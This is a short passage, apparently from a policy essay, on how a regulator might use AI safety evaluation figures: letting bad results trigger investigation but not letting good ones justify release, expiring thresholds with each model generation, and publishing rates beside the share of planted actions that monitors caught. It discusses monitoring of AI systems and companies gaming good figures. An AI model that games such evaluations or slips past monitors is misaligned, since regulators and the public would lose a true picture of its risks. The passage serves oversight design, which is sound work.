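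Much of this danger depends on what a good result allows a company to do. A regulator could let bad figures trigger an investigation but never let good ones justify a release or reduce inspection. It could also make each threshold expire when a new generation of models arrives, unless experts renew it. These rules would give companies less to gain from good figures, and so less reason to game them. The public might still take Green to mean safe, so at first the regulator could publish the rate without a colour, next to the share of planted actions that the monitors caught.
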